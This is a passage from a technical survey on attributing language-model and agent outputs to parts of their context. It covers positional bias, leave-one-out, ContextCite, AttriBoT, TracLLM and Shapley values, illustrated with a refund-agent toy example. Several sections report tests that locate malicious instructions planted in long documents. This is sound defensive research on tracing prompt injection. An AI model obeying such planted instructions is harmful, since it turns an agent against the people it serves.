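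Seven models did worse with the small versions and were more sensitive to their position, with accuracy falling when the document came later. The small versions did contain enough information, since GPT-4o answered 98% of the biomedical questions when given only the small document, against 100% with the large one. However, the larger versions differ in more than length. In the genetic example, the returned rows repeat the gene and its location, so the model has several chances to find them. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of repetition. Either way, a one-line refund rule is probably more sensitive to position than a full page about refunds.

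The favoured position also varies. Bianchi and colleagues' models did best with short evidence near the beginning, but *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that relevant passages worked best at the end. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* found that the bias depended on the type and number of documents and extended beyond the middle of the context. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that task difficulty and context length both affect such measurements. An investigator therefore can't measure a position curve on one model and use it to correct another model's scores.

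Some of the disagreement may come from small samples. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), a reproducibility study, drew repeated subsets of search topics and found that small sets could hide or exaggerate ordering effects. With larger fixed sets, document order and context size still mattered, but their effects depended strongly on the model and the quality of the search results.

### Causes in the architecture, and length as a separate factor

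Causal attention favours early text in a deep network, as Wu and colleagues proved for an idealised stack of layers. Their theorem also gives a ceiling for every later token. After t layers, the share of influence that comes from the j-th token is at most

C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The ceiling falls with depth, and it falls faster for larger j. If a deletion moves a span from position 900 to position 500 and the constants stay the same, the ceiling on that span's influence rises, whatever the span contains. Its actual influence need not rise, because a ceiling isn't a prediction.

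In the same analysis, relative position encodings such as rotary encoding tend to favour nearby tokens within a layer, while the causal mask increases the importance of early tokens from layer to layer. These opposing effects are a plausible reason for the dip in the middle, where text is neither early nor close to the question. Wu and colleagues also show that sliding-window attention slows the drift towards the first token without stopping it, so hybrid models that use it in some layers may have a different bias from older models.

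Deleting context also shortens the prompt, which could change outputs independently of position bias. Du and colleagues tested the effect of length by putting whitespace before the evidence, which kept the evidence directly in front of the question at every prompt length. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for Mistral-7B.

They also masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. With 3,750 masked tokens, accuracy fell by between 1.7 and 11.3 points, depending on the model and task. With 30,000, it fell by between 7.9 and 50 points. The evidence came before the filler in this test, so adding filler also moved the evidence further from the question. The mask itself may also have lowered accuracy. On a set of coding problems, Llama-3.1-8B lost 50 points with 30,000 masked tokens but only 19.4 with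 the same length of whitespace.

These are small models from 2024, and 3,750 tokens is a large deletion, so the change in length from removing a one-line tool output should by itself have little effect.

### Why reordering search results may change little

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the practice of searching a collection of documents and adding the best matches to the prompt. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, argue that position matters much less in such systems than controlled tests suggest. They first ran a controlled test of their own, moving one relevant passage among four weak distractors, which are irrelevant passages that seldom tempt the model to answer. Qwen 2.5 7B had the following accuracy:

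| Place of the relevant passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |

The researchers then moved a hard distractor, a passage that looks relevant but lacks the answer, through the same five positions. It misled the model more often at the beginning or end (36% to 44%) than in the middle (28% to 34%). Text at the beginning or end thus has more influence on the output, whether it is relevant or distracting. With the relevant passage first, accuracy was 75.1% when a hard distractor was third and 72.9% when it was last.

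Real search results tend to contain both relevant and misleading passages near the top. More than 60% of queries had at least one hard distractor among the first ten results, and better search systems returned more harmful ones. When the researchers put the top-ranked results in the positions the model favoured, they strengthened both kinds of passage. They compared five ways of ordering the top five passages, on 1,500 questions in total. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5%, and Qwen 2.5 7B between 68.5% and 71.7%. No ordering differed significantly from random shuffling for any of the four models.

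This is good evidence that operators of such systems gain little from rearranging their results. It doesn't show that the models ignore position, because the explanation works only if they respond to it. Suppose moving the top result into last place strengthens its influence in every prompt. In some prompts the result holds the right answer and in others it misleads, so average accuracy hardly changes. But the attribution score for that result could change in every prompt.

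### Stable averages and changing answers

An auditor usually wants to explain one action, so it matters how often a new order changes an individual answer. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, give a formula that separates the two questions. They studied models that read several candidate documents in one prompt and give each a score. If x is the query with its candidates and π is their order, the scores are

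f(x, π) = μ(x) + δ(x, π)

where μ is the average over all orders and δ is the part that depends on this order. By definition δ averages to zero, but it can be large in any single prompt. Averaging over several orders gives an estimate of μ, at the cost of one run per order.

Frohmann and colleagues compared five trained scorers whose ranking quality differed by at most 0.01 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. They then shuffled the candidate documents and checked which ones scored above a fixed cutoff. The sets from two different orders overlapped by 0.66 for the least stable scorer and 0.84 for the most stable. Part of this instability arose because the 100 candidates went to the model in batches of 20, so shuffling changed which documents shared a prompt as well as their order.

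The team also tested models that choose the best of several responses. Across ten random orders of the responses, a model without special training picked the right response in some orders and a wrong one in others for 65.4% of queries.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so not every changed answer is due to order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tested models that read both text and images. Across six orderings, the average flip rate was 0.26 when the order of ranked documents changed and 0.41 when the order of evidence passages changed. On one set of image questions, it also repeated runs in the same order. For one model, the flip rate was 0.03 with the order fixed and 0.10 with the images reordered, so reordering accounted for most of the changes. For another model, the rates were 0.10 and 0.14, so most of the changes would have happened without reordering.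 Teacher forcing avoids the sampling part of this noise, but a study that compares fresh runs also needs to repeat runs in the same order.

*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested how the order of items affects models that process many items in one prompt. Accuracy was generally highest when the items with the most common label came first, and more than half of the models did worst when those items were in the middle. Accuracy differed more between orderings than between random selections of items, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain the differences between orderings.

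Agents also choose among tools, usually from a list of names and descriptions in the prompt. The nearest well-measured case is answering multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues gave models a standard four-option exam with the correct answer under the same letter throughout each run. When Qwen3-1.7B answered directly after seeing five examples, its accuracy was 56.9 points lower with the correct answer at B than at A. When answering directly without examples, GPT-5.2 varied by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-V4 by 8.1. Asking the models to think step by step cut DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's unchanged.

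Option A always came first in these tests, so a preference for the letter A would look the same as a preference for first place. Tool lists use names instead of letters and often have many more than four entries, so the figures may not transfer to them. The figures still suggest caution with ablations that change the positions of the remaining tools. If an investigator deletes the first tool's description to see why an agent chose the fourth, the fourth tool moves up to third place, and some of the change in its probability may come from that move.

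### When attribution scores depend on position

The results so far concern model behavior, but an explanation method can add a bias of its own. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova et al., 2025) introduces a test that can detect wrong explanations. In the test, a model receives two documents with different false answers to the same question. In one example, the first document places the football club Newport County in Ankara and the second places it in Calgary. A model that answers "Calgary" must have taken the answer from the second document, so a good explanation should rank that document's words above those of the first.

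The researchers tested four methods on five models of up to 7 billion parameters. Ablation replaces each token in turn with a padding token and measures how much support for the answer falls. Integrated gradients estimates each token's effect by tracking the model's response as the input changes gradually from padding to the real text. The other two methods use attention weights. One takes them from an influential attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention) in the last layer, and the other takes them from the head that most favoured the chosen answer over its rival.

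When the documents were long, ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later document, even when the answer came from the earlier one. The attention methods had the opposite tendency. Both patterns remained after the researchers swapped the documents, so their content can't explain the patterns.

The researchers grouped the cases by the model's answer, so a model's preference for the later document, which would make it answer "Calgary" more often, can't by itself explain why a method ranks the unused document higher. Nor can it easily explain why two families of methods favor opposite positions on the same models and prompts. At least one family seems to add a bias, although each could instead be measuring something real but different, since a model could attend more to early words while its answer is more sensitive to changes in late ones. Sun and colleagues don't determine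 how much of the effect comes from the models and how much from the methods.

Replacing a token with padding keeps all other tokens in place, so the bias in the ablation scores can't come from shifts in their positions. An unfamiliar padding token may disrupt the model more when it is close to the question. If so, using equal-length padding instead of deletion would remove the error caused by shifting tokens but leave the error caused by the padding's distance from the question.

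A swap experiment on an agent can partly separate the two kinds of bias. If the agent's action changes when two documents trade places, the model itself is sensitive to position. If the action's probability stays the same but the documents' scores change, the attribution method is suspect. Even then, the model may have relied on a different document to reach the same action, which would be a real change in what influenced it.

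Relevance scores depend even more strongly on order. An attention-based reranker puts a query after a set of documents and ranks the documents by how much attention each receives from the query's tokens. In *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026) scored the same documents in five orders, using 80 queries from each of two collections. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of documents, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when they agree on none.

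Across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, tau ranged from 0.179 to 0.292. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 0.285, but its table lists 0.292 for Qwen3-4B.) If there are no ties, a tau of 0.292 means two orderings agreed on which of two documents was more relevant about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Rerankers of this kind usually correct for position with a second run, in which "N/A" replaces the query. The corrected score is

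S(d) = s(d, query) − s(d, "N/A")

where s is the attention that document d receives. The second run estimates how much attention a document would get from its position and format alone. Subtracting it raised tau to between 0.298 and 0.485, and it also improved the rankings. On a collection of scientific claims, Qwen3-4B's ranking quality rose from 0.361 to 0.561, and its standard deviation across orders fell from 0.085 to 0.020. Even at a tau of 0.485, two orderings disagree on about a quarter of all pairs. One likely reason is that a later document's internal representation already contains information from earlier ones, so a new order changes more than a fixed bonus for each place.

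The correction can also remove information about relevance. In one task, each query came with a long description of the user, which remained in the prompt during the "N/A" run and drew attention to documents that suited that user. Subtracting that run lowered Gemma-3-4B's ranking quality from 0.578 to 0.275. When Karypis and colleagues removed the description from the "N/A" run, quality rose to 0.825. A baseline for position is only useful if it contains no information about relevance, and the same applies to a placeholder in an ablation.

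These tau values measure how attention scores change. The experiment didn't test whether the models' answers changed with them, so the values don't show that ablation scores are equally unstable.

### Moving a document by one or two places

Deleting one short document usually moves the others by one place. In Cuconasu and colleagues' controlled test, accuracy at neighbouring places differed by between 0.2 and 2.8 points. The largest difference was a fall from 82.7% in fifth place to 79.9% in fourth. If the probability of an agent's action fell by the same amount, from 0.827 to 0.799, its log-probability would fall by 0.034. The tracking record in the refund example scored 1.79, about fifty times as much, so an error of this size wouldn't affect the conclusion that the agent used it.

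These figures are only a rough guide, because deleting a document is not the same as swapping places. After a deletion, for example, the last document has a new rank but still comes right before the question. None of the tests above measured exactly this change. Li and colleagues also tested positions four or five places apart, so we can't tell from their results whether accuracy changes smoothly in between.

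Small scores are less reliable. In a prompt with 20 documents, most may have little influence, and the ranking of documents that score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 could largely reflect which text moved when each one was removed. An investigator can usually trust which document ranks first but shouldn't read much into the order of the rest.

Averages also don't limit the error in a single case. A drop of 2.8 points could mean a slight change in every prompt, or a complete change of answer in 28 prompts out of 1,000 and no change in the others. If moving one place lowers the probability of an action from 0.9 to 0.3, the positional part of the score is 1.1, as large as the score of an important document. Frohmann and colleagues measured frequent changes of decision, so such cases are a realistic possibility. To find out whether a given refund is one of them, the investigator has to test that prompt,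 for example with an empty span. The error may also be larger for methods that delete many documents at once, because a document can move from 20th place to 10th.

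## Leave-one-out scores and linear surrogate models

Leave-one-out scoring deletes one span of the context at a time and measures how far the action's log-probability falls. Scoring all n spans takes n + 1 passes through the model, one for the full context and one for each deletion.

In the toy game, deleting the empty line moves the refund rule into first place and raises the value from 0.6 to 1, so the empty line scores −0.4. Deleting the rule lowers the value from 0.6 to 0, so the rule scores 0.6. Deleting the first span moves all the later ones up, while deleting the last moves only the question, so two scores in the same list can contain quite different positional errors.

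### AttriBoT's shortcuts

Leave-one-out is slow on long contexts because every sentence needs its own pass. Prompts from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several documents, contain about 41 sentences. In an agent's history, *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* treats every component before the target action as a candidate. Liu and colleagues' system, AttriBoT, can speed up the calculation more than 300-fold by combining several shortcuts, which differ in how they treat positions.

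The first is caching. Because of causal attention, deleting the tenth sentence leaves the keys and values of the first nine unchanged, so AttriBoT reuses them and recomputes only the text after the deletion, which moves up to close the gap. Caching halves the arithmetic in theory, and in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast. The scores match ordinary leave-one-out apart from rounding errors, so they contain the same positional confound. Reusing the later sentences' keys and values as well would save more time, but it would be a different ablation, closer to an attention mask, because those sentences would keep their original positions and any information from the deleted one.

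The second shortcut scores whole paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then scores sentences within a new context made only of those paragraphs. In the paper's example, this reduces ten paragraphs to two. If these were the third and the ninth, they would become adjacent, and the sentence scores would describe a two-paragraph prompt that the model never received. In the toy game, this step would drop the empty line, which has the lower score. The rule would then come first, and deleting it would lower the value from 1 to 0, giving it a score of 1 instead of the 0.6 it has in the real prompt.

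Dropping paragraphs is safe if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between these values for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the method should rarely discard an important paragraph. The correlation doesn't cover the second step, which scores the sentences in a rearranged context.

The third shortcut uses a smaller model from the same family to compute the scores for the large model's response. On HotpotQA, scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. This shortcut assumes that both models respond similarly to position and content. Smaller models can be more sensitive to position, as Li and colleagues found for the Qwen3 family, so a small proxy may add positional errors that the large model's scores don't have.

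AttriBoT can also use the small model only to select spans, which the large model then scores in a much shorter prompt. This also changes the arrangement of the context. Keeping the 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sentences retained 85% of those with exceptionally high scores under the 70-billion-parameter model.

### ContextCite's random deletions

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many spans at once. For each run it keeps every span with probability one half, joins the kept spans into a shorter context, and computes the probability p of the original response by teacher forcing. It converts p to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity and therefore suits a linear model better than a probability does. After a number of such runs, it fits

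ŷ = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if the run kept span i and 0 if not. The fitted equation is the surrogate model, and the weight wᵢ is the span's score.

The fitting method is LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of d spans matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k log d. In one of the paper's examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 99.

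Using the logit also changes which effects look large. In the refund example, deleting the tracking record lowered the command's probability from 0.684 to 0.114, a drop of 1.79 in log-probability but 2.82 in logits. If the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the drop is only 0.009 in log-probability but 2.31 in logits. A slight positional disturbance to a near-certain action can therefore look like a substantial influence. This is mainly a concern when auditing short, confident tool calls, because the two scales almost coincide for long responses, whose total probability is tiny.

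### How arrangement enters the weights

The random contexts contain about half of the original spans, so most documents stand further forward than in the real prompt. When a run keeps document j, each of the j − 1 documents before it is present with probability one half, so its average place is

1 + (j − 1)/2

When each document is kept with probability 1/2, document 20 appears in position 10.5 on average. It stays in its original position only if all 19 earlier documents are kept, which happens about once in 524,288 draws. A surrogate model fitted to 32 or even 256 runs therefore almost certainly has no data on how the language model behaves with that document in its original position.

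A span's weight reflects the difference between runs with it and runs without it. Including the span moves every later document back one place and every earlier document further from the question. The weight combines the average effect of these shifts with the effect of the span's information.

The toy game has only four subsets, so we can fit the linear model to all of them by hand. We fit the game's values directly because 0 and 1 have no finite logits, and we leave out the LASSO penalty.

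| Output 1 (empty) | Output 2 (rule) | Value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Deleted | 0 | 0.1 |
| Kept | Deleted | 0 | −0.1 |
| Deleted | Kept | 1 | 0.9 |
| Kept | Kept | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Each output is present in half of the rows, and equally often with and without the other. In such a balanced design, the least-squares weight is the average value with the output minus the average value without it:

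w₁ = (0 + 0.6)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = −0.2

w₂ = (1 + 0.6)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.8

The constant b is 0.1. The fit misses every value by 0.1 because an additive model can't represent an effect that occurs only when both outputs are present.

The empty line thus gets −0.2 from the linear fit and −0.4 from leave-one-out. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves that fitting a linear model to all subsets gives each item its Banzhaf value, which is the average change from adding the item to a random subset of the others. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) uses it to value training data. Adding the empty line changes the value by 0 when the rule is absent and by −0.4 when it is present, which averages to −0.2. Leave-one-out gives −0.4 because it uses only the case in which everything else is present. The linear fit looks less biased because it includes runs with no rule to move, but it does not correct for position.

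With more documents, the surrogate model can contain a positional error where leave-one-out has none. Let f(r) be the value when the rule stands in place r and all the other documents are empty. An empty document that comes before the rule gets the weight

w = ½ · E[f(R + 1) − f(R)]

where R is the rule's place in a random context without that document, E is the average over such contexts, and ½ is the chance that the rule is present. Suppose the rule is the last of 20 documents, and f falls by 0.05 with each place from the first to the tenth and then stays level. Leave-one-out gives every empty document a score of 0, because it makes no difference whether the rule stands 20th or 19th. The linear fit gives each of them about −0.01, because in the shorter contexts the rule often stands among the first ten. The LASSO penalty would probably remove such small weights, but it would only shrink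 one of −0.2.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues name dependent sentences, such as those about John and Charlie, as a possible problem with deletion. Leave-one-out causes the misreading of "He" only in the run that deletes Charlie's sentence. Random deletion causes it in about an eighth of runs, those that keep the sentences about John and "He" but delete Charlie's.

Headings can cause a similar problem. For HotpotQA, ContextCite keeps a document's title as long as any of the document's sentences remain. Deleting the last remaining sentence therefore also deletes the title, so that sentence's weight can include part of the title's effect.

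### TracLLM's search over groups

Neither method works well when a context contains several texts that could each produce the output alone. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a search designed for this problem, mainly to trace attacks on language models. Suppose a context has 200 passages and the investigator wants the five most influential. TracLLM splits the context into eight groups of 25 and scores each group as a unit. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and scores the ten new groups in a context that contains only the remaining passages. It repeats these steps until five single passages remain.

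As in AttriBoT's pruning, the context shrinks each round. At most ten passages remain in the final round, so a passage that was 180th in the real prompt is tenth or earlier when it gets its final score. If its original position made the passage harder for the model to use, the final score won't reflect that.

TracLLM also gives more weight to high scores. It measures how much a group adds to various sets of other groups and averages only the largest fifth of the results. It then combines several scoring methods by taking the highest score each passage receives. Wang and colleagues do this because a text may matter only in combination with another. For example, "Bob is taller than Charlie" does little to show that Alice is taller than Charlie unless "Alice is taller than Bob" is also present.

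By taking the largest effect, TracLLM tends to discard positional errors that lower a score and keep those that raise it. In the toy game, the empty line's effect is 0 without the rule and −0.4 with it, so the largest effect is 0, which happens to be correct. But if the rule had a value of 1 in second place and 0.6 in first, the line's effects would be 0 and 0.4, and the largest would be 0.4.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses an extension of AttriBoT that sets negative leave-one-out scores to zero and converts the rest into shares, which introduces a similar imbalance. In the original toy game, the rule would get a 100% share and the empty line 0%. Investigators would no longer see the −0.4, which might have led them to notice a problem with the method.

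Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on documents of about 11,000 words, split into 100-word passages, with a malicious instruction inserted five times at random places. On average, only 17% of the five passages that leave-one-out ranked highest contained the instruction. The figure was 72% for ContextCite with 500 random contexts and 94% for TracLLM. Leave-one-out failed because deleting one copy left four others that could produce the same output. Scoring each passage alone also reached 94%, but when the attack needed two passages working together, it found only 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

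### Why the usual tests miss the confound

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution scores in two ways. The first deletes the k highest-scoring spans together and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. The second, the linear datamodeling score, deletes random sets of spans. For each set, it adds up the scores of the remaining spans to predict the effect, then calculates the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and semantic similarity.

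Both tests delete text and join what remains, just as the methods do. For k = 1, the first test measures the leave-one-out score of the chosen span, so no method can beat leave-one-out on it. If deleting an empty line changes the output by rearranging the prompt, the tests reward a method for predicting that change.

We can calculate this credit in the toy game. A method that measured only information would give the empty line 0 and the rule 0.6. Across the four subsets, its predictions would have a rank correlation of 0.943 with the actual values. Leave-one-out, which gives the empty line −0.4, would reach 0.949. The score that contains the positional error therefore does slightly better on the test.

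Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suggest that users hold back a few runs with random deletions and check whether the surrogate model predicts their results. This is a good test of linear fit, and it would detect the failure they expect when many sources repeat the same fact. But the held-back runs rearrange the text in the same way as the runs used for fitting, so a surrogate model can pass the test while its weights still mix the effects of information and position.

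Tests of approximation methods have the same limitation. Liu and colleagues judge AttriBoT by how well it recovers the spans with the highest leave-one-out scores under the large model, so reproducing that model's positional errors counts as success. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate all leave-one-out scores at once, provided the model meets a stability condition. Such a guarantee limits the error in approximating the scores, but the scores themselves can still differ from the effect of the information alone.

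Researchers who study explanations of other models know this problem well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a common way to test attribution scores, which is to alter the input and compare the observed change with the one the scores predict. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that the result depends heavily on what replaces the removed input. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested such evaluations on image networks for which the researchers knew which pixels mattered. When the evaluation changed pixels to values that were absent from the training data, its ranking of attribution methods agreed much less with the known answer.

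*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that standard tests can be unfair to methods whose scores cause different amounts of information to be lost, and adjusts for the expected information loss. This is a partial remedy because it doesn't account for changes in position. Two deletions can remove equal amounts of information and still shift different parts of the prompt.

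Planted text provides a more independent test, because the experimenter knows what caused the output without deleting anything. ContextCite ranked an inserted malicious instruction first in more than 95% of cases, and TracLLM's results above come from the same kind of test. These results are good reasons to trust both methods to find a strong attack, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary documents, because only a very large positional error would push a malicious instruction like this out of the top ranks.

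Results are worse when the model could have taken a fact from several places. *Cited but Unused*, which found leave-one-out weak at identifying where claims came from, also tested ContextCite with 64 random deletions per claim. With one Qwen model, ContextCite scored 0.507, where 0.5 is chance, and leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims. The paper attributes this to redundancy, so the result isn't evidence of a positional error. It does show that a method can do well on deletion tests but fail at a task auditors care about.

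A better test of the confound would be to fit the scores on prompts with text deleted, then check their predictions on prompts where placeholders replace the removed text and keep the remaining text in its original position.

### Using one model to explain another

When auditors can't see a closed model's token probabilities, they may score the context with an open model instead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models answered 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. The researchers then deleted each sentence in turn, including sentences in the instructions, and measured how much the log-odds of "true" against "false" changed.

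The comparison between models uses r², the share of the variation in one model's results that a linear relation with the other's explains. The median r² over all pairs of models was 0.718 for the answers themselves, 0.451 for the deletion scores, and only 0.168 for scores of single words. Two models can therefore give the same answer while depending on different sentences.

The gap between answers and scores is partly due to the researchers pooling questions whose correct answer was "true" with those whose correct answer was "false". Two models that get most answers right will agree on which questions are true and false, which raises r² for the answers. Among questions whose correct answer was "false", the median r² values were almost equal, at 0.407 for answers and 0.429 for deletion scores.

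Random variation between runs explains very little of the disagreement. When Chlenski and colleagues repeated the experiment, the open models gave identical results, and two runs of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.953.

These results are much less encouraging than AttriBoT's. AttriBoT's correlation of 0.94 corresponds to an r² of 0.88, whereas the two closest Qwen models in this study, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, reached only 0.561. The tasks differ, and AttriBoT's proxy scores a whole written response while this study compares two possible answers. A proxy that works for one kind of output may not work for another.

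The study controls for sentence length, but this doesn't rule out positional effects. Longer sentences receive more attention, and deleting them changes a model's internal state more, so length alone could make two models look alike. Chlenski and colleagues therefore removed the part of each internal measure that a sentence's word count could predict. Over all sentences, this changed no median by more than 0.021. They also report in the main text that controlling for length changes the agreement between deletion scores by less than 0.05, but the detailed results give length-controlled figures only for the internal measures.

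Fully controlling for word count would still leave most of the positional question open, because the word count of a deleted sentence roughly determines how far the surrounding text moves to close the gap, but not which text moves.

In another of the study's controls, the researchers shuffled one model's scores among sentences with the same position and role (instructions, passage or question). If a fixed bonus for each position explained the agreement between models, the agreement would have survived the shuffle, but the median r² fell to zero. When they also matched the models' answers, r² for passage sentences was only 0.017, compared with 0.404 before shuffling. The models evidently agree about something specific to each prompt, which could still include a shared positional error. For instance, deleting an early sentence might move the same key sentence to a better position for both models.

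An open model can help identify the sentence behind a closed model's answer when that answer rests on one clear piece of evidence. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the questions by how strongly a single passage sentence supported Qwen2.5-14B's answer. In the top third, Qwen's most influential passage sentence matched GPT-4o's 82% of the time, against 29% by chance and 63% for picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In the other two thirds, it matched 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not usefully predict when the two models would agree on the sentence.

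Qwen answered "true" to most of the questions in the top third, often because one sentence stated the answer. A "false" answer may depend on something the passage doesn't mention, and deleting sentences can't attribute that absence to any of them. An agent that approves a refund because nothing in the customer's file forbids it would pose the same problem.

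## Shapley values over documents and tools

Leave-one-out can score both copies of a repeated fact near zero. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game, handles this case better. It credits each document with the value it adds when documents are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. With two copies of a fact, whichever copy is added first gets the credit, so each gets half on average.

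### The formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the value when the model has only the spans in the set S. The value might be the log-probability of the recorded output or a rating of a new answer. With n spans in total, the Shapley value of span i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. With three spans, i joins first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and it joins after one particular other span, and before the remaining one, in a sixth.

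As Patel and colleagues explain, this is the only scoring rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full context minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two spans that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Null player: a span that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if the value is the sum of two measures, each score is the sum of the scores under those measures.

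In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) scored eight Amazon reviews by how much each contributed to a model's summary about the quality of a wireless controller. A review that compared the controller with other versions got 1.83, and one that was mostly about shipping and gifts got 0.17. The eight scores add up to 9.00, so by the efficiency property, the full summary's rating is 9.00 on their scale from 0 to 10.

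### Joining order and prompt order

The Shapley formula uses one value for each set of spans, but a model takes a sequence as input, and the same set can form several sequences. Two tool outputs can form four sets and five sequences, while eight documents can form 256 sets and 109,601 sequences. Every method that runs the model on subsets therefore needs a rule for turning a set into a prompt. The usual rule is deletion, which keeps the remaining spans in their original order and closes the gaps.

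In the toy game, the agent reads an empty line (output 1) and then the refund rule (output 2). Under the usual rule, the set of both outputs has the value 0.6, and the calculation never uses the value of 1 for the reverse sequence. There are two joining orders:

| Joining order | Added by output 1 | Added by output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
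| Average | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The empty line gets a Shapley value of −0.2 and the rule gets 0.8. The linear fit produced the same weights because Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal when there are only two players. With more players they usually differ.

The formula averages over the orders in which spans join, so it does not average out the effect of their position in the prompt. A joining order determines only which spans are already present when another one joins. When the empty line joins second, it still goes in front of the rule, because that is its place in the original prompt. If the rule had come first in the original prompt, the scores would change to 1 for the rule and 0 for the empty line. An average over prompt orders would give the same scores for either original order.

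The Shapley calculation tests documents in different positions, but unevenly. When the jth document is added, the number of documents already present from earlier in the prompt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to j − 1, so the document appears equally often in each position from first to jth. Document 20 appears in all twenty positions, document 1 appears only in the first, and no document appears later than it did in the real prompt. The rule's score of 0.8 is the average of its values in first position (1) and second position (0.6).

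This is still closer to the real prompt than ContextCite's random deletions, which almost never leave document 20 in its original position. In a context of 20 documents, the Shapley formula gives a weight of one twentieth to the case where all the other documents are present, so each document's Shapley value includes one twentieth of its leave-one-out score.

### What the axioms do and don't guarantee

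The scores in the toy game satisfy all the axioms. They are −0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 0.6, as efficiency requires. The empty line is not a null player, because adding it to the rule lowers the value by 0.4. The null-player axiom guarantees a score of zero only for spans that never change the value, and a span without relevant information can still change it.

Symmetry can be misread in a similar way. It guarantees equal Shapley values only to players that are interchangeable in the game, and two documents with the same wording may not be. Suppose the context holds one copy of the refund rule, then an empty line, then a second copy, and that the value depends on the position of the first remaining copy among the items left in the context: 1 in first place and 0.6 in second. Every set containing a copy is then worth 1, except the empty line with the second copy, which is worth 0.6. The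 copies aren't interchangeable, because the empty line with the first copy is worth 1. Averaging over the six joining orders gives 0.63 to the first copy, 0.43 to the second and −0.07 to the empty line. If the copies came from two publishers paid in proportion to these values, the second would receive about a third less for identical text.

Negative scores can also be misleading in a payment scheme. Ye and Yoganarasimhan treat a negative value as a sign that the search system should not have retrieved the document for that query, and suggest that the platform could remove it. Removing the empty line would help in this prompt, but its negative score comes from its position rather than its content.

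### How the methods build their subsets

The methods differ in what they hold fixed while they remove spans. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) holds the answer fixed. Its tool, RAG-E, compares how a search system ranks documents with how much the language model uses them. RAG-E generates one answer from all the documents, then uses teacher forcing to measure how support for each token of that answer changes with different subsets of the documents. The documents stay in the search system's order, from most to least relevant.

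Testing every subset of ten documents would take 1,024 runs, so RAG-E builds on KernelSHAP. This method fits a surrogate model as ContextCite does, but gives extra weight to very small and very large subsets, which makes the coefficients approximate Shapley values. RAG-E draws a pool of subsets in complementary pairs, matching each subset with the documents it leaves out. It then fits the linear model to each of 200 random samples from this pool and averages the results. For ten documents, RAG-E proposes a pool of 100 subsets.

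In tests with five documents, these averages were closer to the exact Shapley values than the estimates from ordinary KernelSHAP. This improves only sampling accuracy, so if the exact value for an empty line is −0.2, a better approximation will come closer to −0.2.

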